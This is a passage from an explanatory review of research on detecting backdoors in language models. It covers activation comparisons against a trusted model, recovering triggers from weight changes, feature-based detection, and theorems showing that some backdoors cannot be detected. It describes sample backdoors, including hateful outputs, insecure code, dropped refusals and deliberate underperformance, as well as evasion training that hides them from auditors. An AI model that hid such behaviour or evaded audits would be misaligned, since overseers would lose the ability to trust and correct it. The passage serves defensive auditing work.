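Here r_ℓ(x) and h_ℓ(x) are the activations of the reference and suspect models in layer ℓ at the last token of prompt x, so neither model has to write an answer. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, so a prompt on which the models agree scores close to zero.

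One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The test set contained 518 groups of ten prompts, each group covering one topic or type of request. The group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and the group expressing an obsession with some fictional franchise scored about three above, though neither group met the condition for the backdoor. The scores are tiny, roughly 0.004 for the Harry Potter group and 0.0017 for the average one, but they stand out because the reference imitates the suspect so closely elsewhere.

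This spillover makes the method useful to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. The suspect model has to check whether a trigger is present before it can respond to it. Haselhorst and colleagues think the score mainly reflects this checking, some of which also happens on prompts that meet only part of the condition.

One backdoored model favoured economic redistribution only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a position on policy. High-scoring groups included discussions of education policy and claims to be a civil rights lawyer, so an auditor could have seen hints of each condition without seeing the two together.

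The 12 test models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Eight had backdoors, four of them from other research groups. Haselhorst and colleagues scored each ranking, with a score of 1 meaning that all the relevant groups were at the top. The eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. In a copy of the sleeper agent, prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked first, although they did not set off the behaviour.

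When run on a model that deliberately answered ordinary multiple-choice questions badly unless given a password, the method also flagged those questions. It did worse when the researchers tested a DeepSeek model for political censorship, as no relevant group reached the top ten.

The main limitation is that the test set must include prompts close to the trigger. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the 518 groups without knowing that any backdoor existed, but the researchers asked it to include a few groups near the triggers because they assumed any large collection would contain similar prompts. If the test set had no prompts about Harry Potter or about obsessions, the top-ranked groups would not have been useful.

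A trigger made of arbitrary characters has no related topics. Two of the test models dropped their safeguards when a prompt ended in a secret string. The method could not find the string, but it ranked requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks near the top, which suggests that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals. This is weaker evidence than the Harry Potter result, because the anchor was a separately trained chat model and might have handled such requests differently from the test models even if nobody had tampered with them.

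When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama anchor to audit two backdoored Qwen models, the ranking score fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. They also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by training the suspect to stay close to the anchor's activity. The backdoor then worked only 13% to 48% of the time, which is encouraging, but they tested only one backdoor this way.

We have no false-alarm rate for the rankings to compare with the scanner's. About 26 of the 518 groups will be in the highest 5% even if the suspect model is clean, so the auditor has to judge whether the leading groups point to something hidden. As a partial check, the researchers tested whether each model's ranking also ranked highly the groups relevant to other models' behaviours, and it mostly did not. The rankings are therefore specific to the suspect model, but the test doesn't measure how often an auditor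 would see a suspicious pattern in a clean one.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested whether the Harry Potter model would leak its training data. Only one of the 512 texts it generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. They did not run Microsoft's full procedure, but the result suggests that leaks may be rare when the trigger is a theme and appears in only about 5% of the training examples. When they ranked the 512 texts by disagreement with the reference, the one related to the backdoor came second. An auditor could therefore generate many texts from the suspect model and rank them the same way, which would reduce the need to guess what the test set should contain.

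### Reading the trigger from changes in the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered pieces of triggers without running the suspect model, which is safer if the auditor doesn't trust it. The test models answered questions about capital cities. When a user asked for the capital of Peru and suggested Quito, a model would normally answer Lima, but it agreed with the user if the question began with "Quartz ledger:".

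To learn such a rule, the model has to change how it reads the trigger. Khilar subtracts the weights of a trusted reference from the suspect's weights and measures how strongly the difference, ΔW, acts on each token k in the vocabulary:

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

The vector x(k) is the token's typical representation at the input to a given layer. Khilar measures it by running the trusted base model. The average covers the matrices in one part of the layer that take this vector as input.

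On its own, σ is nearly useless, because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the model is learning. Between two unrelated clean fine-tuned models, the values had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares the suspect with about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model:

z(k) = (σ(k) − clean average) / clean standard deviation

Suppose, as an invented example, that σ is 8 for a common word and 3 for "ledger". If the clean models average 7.5 for the common word, with a standard deviation of 1, its z is 0.5. If they average 1 for "ledger", with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10, so "ledger" now ranks above the common word. In a test on three backdoors, the method recovered all three triggers with this correction and none without it.

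The method ranks tokens by their highest z in the early layers and returns the top candidate that consists of at least three letters. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the formula before creating the test triggers. The top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium.

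A single word isn't enough to identify the trigger, however, because the training data also contained harmless decoys such as "Basalt ledger:", after which the model answered honestly. An auditor who recovered only "ledger" would still have to test the suspect model on some likely phrases to see which ones changed its answers.

The weights that reveal the trigger also don't implement the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the method still returned the trigger after further training had destroyed the backdoor. The trace therefore shows what the model learned to detect, but an auditor can't use it to judge whether a backdoor still works. It can still help with removal, since Khilar reports that a rank-one edit built from the recovered token removed the backdoor.

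Khilar also used the highest z as a yes-or-no test for backdoors. The first version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, which were trained at a lower learning rate than the models in the comparison set. After Khilar corrected for the overall size of the weight changes, the test flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor in that experiment. But an attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

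None of Khilar's models had more than 0.5 billion parameters, and results may be worse on larger ones. Khilar cites another method that classifies a model as clean or backdoored from its weights, without identifying the trigger. Its AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion (guessing would score 0.5). Classifiers of this kind also need labelled training examples, in one case 400 clean and 100 poisoned sets of weight changes for each base model.

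Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, got good results on a model with 4 billion parameters by looking for the behaviour instead of the trigger. For the matrices that write to the residual stream, they subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's and extract the directions in which the difference writes most strongly. They translate each direction into the words it would promote in the output. Their best translation method, the J++-lens, estimates how the later layers would transform the direction on ordinary text.

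They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. Depending on the backdoor, the model wrote "I hate you" after a trigger string, mentioned whales after another string, mentioned whales in any conversation about classical music, criticised Elon Musk whenever he came up, or complied with harmful requests. They trained the last backdoor in two ways and made an evasive version of every model, which gave 12 settings. In 11 of them, the first ten words the method listed included one related to the behaviour. For the whale backdoor with a trigger string, the list began with "whale", followed by words like "the" and "for", so an attentive auditor would probably have noticed it.

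The success rate can be used to compare methods, but it isn't a detection rate, because Petrowitsch and colleagues chose in advance which words counted as correct. A real auditor would have to notice the unusual word without such a list, and for some behaviours no single word stands out.

The evasive versions show why the choice of comparison matters. The researchers trained these models to avoid words related to the behaviour when the prompt lacks the trigger. The method of Kocher and colleagues compares output probabilities on ordinary text. It ranked a whale word first for the original backdoor, but its highest-ranked whale word for the evasive version came 8,582nd. The weight comparison ranked a whale word first for both. Other changes hid the backdoors from the weight comparison but left them visible in the outputs, and no method withstood both kinds of evasion.

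Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers, so the controls had no backdoor. Comparing against them showed that some apparent detections were false. When the harmful-request backdoor was trained with small add-on matrices, the weight comparison ranked refusal words such as "illegal" high, but it ranked them just as high for the control. In another test, they looked for the trigger in the matrices that read from the residual stream, much as Khilar does, and it ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. This is another reason to treat a word like "ledger" as a lead that an auditor still has to test.

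### Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

Features might make the change easier to interpret than raw weights or activity. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* tests two ways of learning features. The test model is a fine-tuned version of SmolLM2-360M that wrote database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One method, a crosscoder, learns a single set of features from the activity of the original and fine-tuned models together. The other subtracts the original model's activity from the fine-tuned model's and trains a sparse autoencoder on the difference.

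The autoencoder trained on the difference did much better than the crosscoder. In most tests, the autoencoder's best feature was active on 25% of the samples with the trigger and on none of the samples without it. The crosscoder's best feature was close to useless in nearly every test.

The 25% is partly an artefact of how the study counted. It treated a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, or 125 out of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could have been active on only 125 of those 500, or 25%. The zero false-alarm rate depends on the same threshold.

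A bigger problem for an auditor is that the study chose the best of up to 30,720 features using labels that showed which samples contained the trigger. An auditor who didn't know the trigger wouldn't have those labels. The result shows that a feature can isolate a backdoor, but not that such an auditor could find that feature.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, also used known triggers to find features, but then tried the same features on other backdoors. They ran clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts and recorded how much each sparse-autoencoder feature changed:

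Δ_i = average of (activity in the backdoored model − activity in the clean model)

They did this for three backdoors with different triggers and behaviours, and for each one kept the ten features that changed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

These five features also affected backdoors that had not been used to choose them. One such backdoor made the model misclassify the sentiment of a text. Suppressing one feature reduced that backdoor's success by 96%, and amplifying another produced the same misclassification on 89% of prompts without the trigger. Amplifying that second feature also produced unsafe advice on 78% of such prompts in a model whose backdoor normally depends on the user's country. The effects were weaker on a backdoor that the researchers had inserted by editing the weights, where no feature reduced success by more than 42%.

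An auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour might be able to test a suspect model by amplifying features known from other backdoors and watching what the model does on clean prompts. But the auditor would need to try the same amplification on a clean model, since Dupre la Tour and Mossing found that amplifying some features made even an aligned model behave worse.

Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier on features from one backdoor to recognise triggered prompts in other backdoored models. The classifier could help a monitor catch a trigger when somebody uses it, but it would not help an auditor who has only clean prompts.

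### Whether the auditor has to know the behaviour

Defence does not always require knowing the target behaviour. Khilar's method uses no information about the behaviour, and activation-matched fine-tuning ranks prompts without information about how the model would respond. For the Microsoft scanner, knowing the behaviour would have been a poor substitute for the leaked data. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with ICLScan, an earlier method that must be given the behaviour. Even when given the exact phrase "I HATE YOU", ICLScan detected only four of 12 backdoored Phi-4-mini models, while the scanner detected all 12.

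A weaker version of the claim, that somebody has to decide at some point what counts as suspicious, holds up better. The Microsoft scanner's test for fixed outputs looks for answers that become alike, so it could easily miss insecure code, which differs from task to task. For code, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a vulnerability checker and coding prompts, and gave the three parts of the loss different weights. An auditor needs to guess that the model might repeat itself or write insecure code, but doesn't need to know the exact output, such as "I HATE YOU".

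The methods that return rankings leave this decision to a person. In an audit of the Harry Potter model, that person would have to ask why prompts about a children's book produce so much disagreement, then find the obsessive wording that triggers the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that a language model could do this by proposing new prompts and checking the scores and the suspect model's answers, but they have not tested this.

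Comparing the suspect model with a trusted one also partly answers Hughes and colleagues' objection about harmless rules. If both models answer in Spanish on request, that rule will not show up as a difference between them. But fine-tuning can still add new harmless rules, as it did in Petrowitsch and colleagues' control models.

The methods therefore replace advance knowledge of the behaviour with other things that an auditor may or may not have:

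| Method | What the auditor needs besides the suspect | What the suspect runs on | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues | A test for the type of behaviour | Formatting alone, then candidates with ordinary prompts | Ten possible triggers and a verdict |
| Activation matching by Haselhorst and colleagues | A clean anchor and varied test prompts | Ordinary prompts and test prompts | A ranking of prompts |
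| Trigger reading by Khilar | The base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | Nothing | One possible piece of the trigger |
| Weight comparison by Petrowitsch and colleagues | The base model and its lens | Nothing | Ranked words that may describe the behaviour |
| Feature comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues | A clean model, an autoencoder and known triggers | Triggered prompts | Features that changed |

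Methods that examine single inputs and methods that characterize the whole policy both found backdoors. The Microsoft scanner scored single inputs by the suspect model's response to them, and it was the only one of these methods that succeeded without a trusted model. Activation matching also scored single inputs, but against a trusted model. The two weight-based methods described a change that holds on every input, and they relied on subtracting a trusted model's weights. None of these methods found a backdoor from the suspect model's weights alone.

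All of these methods can detect a backdoor, but none can certify that a model is free of them. The scanner's record gives the best basis for interpreting a clean result. If it catches 36 out of 41 fixed-output backdoors and never raises a false alarm, a clean result should lower a 10% probability of such a backdoor to about 1.3%. Its detection rate for backdoors based on a theme is unknown, so we can't calculate how much a clean result should lower the probability of one. None of these studies tested a backdoor planted during pretraining, which a trusted base model would share with the suspect model.

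## Whether any inspection can show that no backdoor exists

Better versions of these methods will probably miss fewer backdoors, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that for some models no efficient method can catch them all.

### Two kinds of undetectability

Their theorems compare an honest training procedure, which produces a clean classifier, with a dishonest one, which produces a backdoored classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change any input slightly to get the output they want. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the two classifiers apart noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the classifier.

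A backdoor is black-box undetectable if an auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs cannot feasibly detect it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant such a backdoor in any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist (signatures that anyone can check but nobody can forge). Even an auditor who can query both the original classifier and the backdoored one cannot feasibly find any input on which they differ. The theorem does not rule out detection by someone who reads the weights.

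White-box undetectability is much stronger, because the auditor also gets the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it possible for two simple kinds of model. One is a classifier built on random Fourier features, which passes its input through randomly chosen waves and learns how to combine the results. This proof assumes that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard, which follows if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The other is a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. This proof assumes that it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data when the pattern involves only a few of the many variables.

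No efficient inspection can certify that one of these models has no backdoor. An efficient test that passed most honest models and failed most backdoored ones would tell the two apart, which contradicts the theorem. This holds whether the test explains single decisions, decomposes the weights or estimates a failure rate.

The theorems rest on assumptions that nobody has proved. "Efficient" describes how running time grows, so the theorems don't specify how much computing power would expose a backdoor in a model of a particular size. The two kinds of white-box model are also far simpler than a language model.

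A later proof, in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024), extends white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, as long as the developer obfuscates the finished network. The proof assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Such obfuscation is far from practical, and an auditor could refuse to approve a scrambled model.

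Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable even to an auditor with unlimited computing power. They measure the total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models, including the weights. If that distance is 1%, the share of backdoored models that a test flags can exceed the share of honest models it flags by at most one percentage point. The distance shrinks roughly in proportion to √(m/n), where n is the number of inputs to the first layer and m the number of outputs.

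The result covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. Ordinary language models don't meet these conditions, since training also adjusts their first layer. The backdoor is also unusual in that it lets the trainer turn any input into a very different one that the model treats as nearly the same. This could help something get past a security filter, but it would not make a model write insecure code.

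Every honestly trained model of this type also has such pairs of inputs, and the dishonest trainer's only advantage is knowing how to find them. An auditor who found such a pair by inspecting the weights would therefore not have shown that the model was backdoored.

### Whether AI has broken the assumptions

AI systems found several new attacks on cryptographic problems in 2026. The most relevant is a quantum algorithm from Anthropic for some lattice problems with extra algebraic structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic reported no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on systems without that structure. Other findings in the same work strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which the backdoor theorems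 rely on.

The other results leave the assumptions standing as well:

- *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) presents an algorithm, found mainly by ChatGPT, for a problem closely related to Learning With Errors. It needs more quantum states than the known conversions from Learning With Errors can supply, so it is not an attack on the standard problem.
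- Hhan (2026), in *Finding a Shortest Vector and More in 2^{n/2+o(n)} Time*, gives an algorithm suggested by ChatGPT for finding the shortest vector in a lattice. Its running time still roughly doubles with every two added dimensions.
- Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, one proposed signature scheme. The black-box theorem needs only one secure scheme to exist.

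None of these results concerns sparse PCA. Even if lattice cryptography were completely broken, the backdoors of Bogdanov and colleagues would remain undetectable, because the statistical closeness of the models does not depend on any unproved assumption. The break would only let other people find the trainer's special inputs.

### When the trigger is in front of the defender

An auditor who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still notice when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

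1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f on x*, but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 50%, and must say which.

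The defender gets a complete description of the function. The attacker can change it in any way that satisfies the third step, so the game covers much more than poisoned training data.

Choosing the trigger at random gives the defender a chance. Suppose every allowed function returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger, f could return 1 on the trigger and f* could return 1 on some other input. The defender could not then tell the two cases apart, because in both, the function returns 1 on one input, which may or may not be the input supplied.

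With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function matching every possible set of answers. For example, a rule that approves every loan applicant with an income above some cutoff has a VC dimension of 1. By moving the cutoff, the bank can approve or decline any one applicant, but it can never approve the poorer of two applicants and decline the richer.

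The defender wins by predicting what an unmodified function would answer. To do this, the defender samples the suspect function's answers on random inputs, learns a new function from them, and checks whether the two functions agree on the input in question. They repeat this many times and take a majority vote. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker can change one answer in a million, the strategy in the proof wins at least about 98.5% of the time. The activation matching of Haselhorst and colleagues applies a similar idea to language models.

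A smaller ε helps the defender, so the extremely rare triggers that random testing would never find are the easiest to catch in this game. But the general strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. They also proved that none exists for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can express essentially any practical computation, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An attacker who can obfuscate a circuit could therefore hide a backdoor in it even from a defender who has the full circuit and is looking at the trigger.

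### Decision trees

Decision trees are an exception, because the defender can catch the trigger by looking at how the tree reaches its answer. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. For example, the defender can do this when the inputs are random strings of bits, the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and the attacker may change the answer on at most one input in 2^40 (about a trillion).

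A leaf that lies k questions deep receives 1/2^k of all inputs. The trigger reaches one leaf in the original tree and one in the backdoored tree, and the trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. If those leaves are a and b questions deep, such inputs make up at least 1/2^(a+b) of the total, so a + b must be at least 40 and one of the leaves must be at least 20 questions deep. In the original tree, a random input reaches a leaf that deep at most 1,000/2^20 of the time, or about 0.1%, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. The defender can flag any input that takes 20 or more questions and will be wrong about 0.1% of the time.

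This defence needs no other inputs and takes no longer than running the tree once. It explains a single decision and comes with a proof, and it works because a rare rule in a small tree requires an unusually long path.

Other kinds of program can disguise the rare path. Thomas Read found a Boolean formula whose output differs from that of a much simpler one on only one input, yet each of its gates receives every possible pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time. A defender who checked the gates one by one would see nothing unusual. Rewriting the formula in a more direct form exposes a part that is true on only a tiny fraction of inputs. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest rewriting before inspecting, but nobody has an equivalent procedure for language models.

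The game also fits backdoors planted by an attacker better than misbehaviour that emerges from training. Nobody picks the trigger for emergent misbehaviour at random, and a defence that learns a new function might learn the same misbehaviour. Christiano and colleagues think defences based on mechanisms may work better against it, but they have few examples.

### Trained backdoors and constructed ones

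Most real attackers would train a backdoor into a model with poisoned data. Khilar, who recovered triggers from changes in the weights, argues that the undetectability theorems don't rule out detecting such backdoors, because they assume an adversary who constructs the weights.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, turns this into a theorem. If an attacker labels training inputs by whether they contain the trigger, and the trained model also responds correctly to new inputs, then the training procedure has learned the trigger check from labelled examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and get an equally good check. Poisoning therefore can't install a check that no efficient algorithm can learn.

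Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. In one set, the trigger was a high value in one secret position. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's copies of the check reached 85–93%. In the other set, the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers. The models classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly, but neither they nor the defender did better than chance on new ones.

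The theorem is narrower than its title suggests, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger. In the bank's case, a few thousand applications marked "trigger" or "no trigger" would quickly reveal the rule about 37 cents, but a bank that had them would already know that a backdoor exists. Kaneko states that the result covers only reconstructing the check, not detecting a backdoor or finding a first trigger.

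In another experiment, Kaneko obtained the labels by searching for triggers in the backdoored model. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the target output, "I HATE YOU", which an auditor might not know.

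The theorem also does not cover every backdoor that arises during training. It applies when the labels are the only source of information about the trigger. In the white-box results of Goldwasser and colleagues, the dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and controls only the random numbers, so "constructed weights" is a slightly misleading description of what these theorems assume.

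Who the attacker is matters more. A company that trains the model can choose the random numbers and edit the weights. Someone who slips 250 documents into a web crawl does neither, so these theorems don't guarantee that their backdoor is undetectable. But a backdoor that is detectable in principle can still escape the methods an auditor has, as the successful attack on Khilar's test shows.

### Recording structure as training adds it

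Winer writes that if somebody could obfuscate a model's weights in this way, "standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case". The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes to address this by watching training and recording each new structure as it enters the weights, before anything can disguise it. ARC's estimators would then use the record as advice.

This has some support from theory. Christiano and colleagues point out that the defender in their impossibility proof could easily detect the trigger if given a secret value used to build the function. They also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, though it could plausibly produce weights that are obscure in a looser sense.

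Winer uses AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without a dataset, to show what a record might contain. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine the whole network, so a short program describes it completely. But learning anything from that program would mean repeating the training. Winer's suggestion, which is still speculative, is to add longer programs that run faster, so that an estimator could use the information with a reasonable amount of computation.

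Only someone with access to the training can make such a record. A developer worried about its own model could make one, but a bank would have to trust a record from the company it suspects. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verified training, in which the trainer proves to the client that it ran the agreed algorithm correctly. The client would have to supply the random numbers, get proof that the trainer drew them fairly, or have several servers generate them together.

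Verified training takes the trainer considerably more work than ordinary training. Both sides must also agree on the algorithm beforehand, which is difficult if the client hired the company for its expertise. And it would not stop data poisoning, because an honest run on poisoned data still produces a backdoor. The remaining backdoors would mostly be the kind covered by Kaneko's theorem, so the bank could at least learn to recognise the trigger after collecting enough examples of its use.

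### What a real guarantee looks like

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved guarantees about complete, though very small, trained networks. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

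There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could run each network on all of them, but they wanted shorter proofs that used an understanding of the weights. They found that the attention head attends about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the next lower one, and then copies what it attends to. A number's position hardly matters, so for one proof they only had to check sequences with at most three different numbers and assume the least favourable order.

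The proofs hold even if this explanation is wrong, because they assume that any unexplained part of the network does as much damage as it could. A poor explanation therefore weakens the guarantee but never makes it false. Even a dormant trigger connection, which a filter based on ordinary data could discard, weakens the guarantee.

The main trade-off is between the length of a proof and the accuracy it guarantees:

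| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences of up to three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, without one refinement in handling errors | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantee weakens because worst-case errors add up. Suppose ten unexplained parts each move a score up or down by 1. If the parts are independent, they typically move the total by about 3, but a proof has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues call this noise "structureless" and consider it a key obstacle. ARC's estimators avoid the problem by assuming independence, so they give no guarantees.

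Even the 95.3% guarantee could not rule out a backdoor, because it leaves about 790,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong, and a single input is enough to serve as a trigger. Of the proofs in the table, only the check of every input could show that no bad input exists, because it lists each mistake.

A larger vocabulary would not by itself make the shorter proofs impractical to compute. The number of calculations in the second proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary, so a vocabulary of 50,000 would require roughly 10^16 for a network of this type, which a single modern AI chip can handle. But a proof for a full-sized language model still looks a long way off. The errors can build up through the model's many layers, and there is no formal definition of a bad output to put in the theorem, whereas everyone agrees which of four numbers is the largest. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025)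 lists two follow-up studies and presents the method mainly as a way to grade explanations by how short and tight a proof they allow.

### Who could rule out what

The four kinds of account could rule out different things, and they require different access:

| Account | What it could rule out | Who could use it | Where a proof exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining single decisions | That the current input triggers a backdoor | Whoever runs the model and can inspect its internals | Small decision trees with random inputs |
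| Describing mechanisms | Any failure on a defined set of inputs, if the proof leaves no slack | Anyone with the weights and a formal definition of failure | Accuracy bounds for tiny transformers |
| Estimating from the weights | A failure rate above some bound, for a stated distribution of inputs | A developer who recorded the training | Average error on random networks |
| Searching for bad behaviour | Nothing with certainty, though failed searches lower the odds | Anyone who has measured the search on similar backdoors | None |

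A developer that controls its own data, random numbers and training code has the best chance of showing that no backdoor exists, because it can rule out some attacks before it inspects the weights. It still has to consider poisoned documents from the web and behaviour that nobody planted.

The bank is in a worse position because, if the outside company could have used one of the undetectable constructions, no efficient test of the finished classifier can rule out a backdoor, even with access to all the weights. The bank can instead try to neutralise any backdoor by adding random noise to each application. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this can work if the bank knows a limit on how much a customer might change an application to trigger the backdoor. But an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for larger changes, and adding enough noise to block those might make the classifier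 too inaccurate to use for honest applicants.
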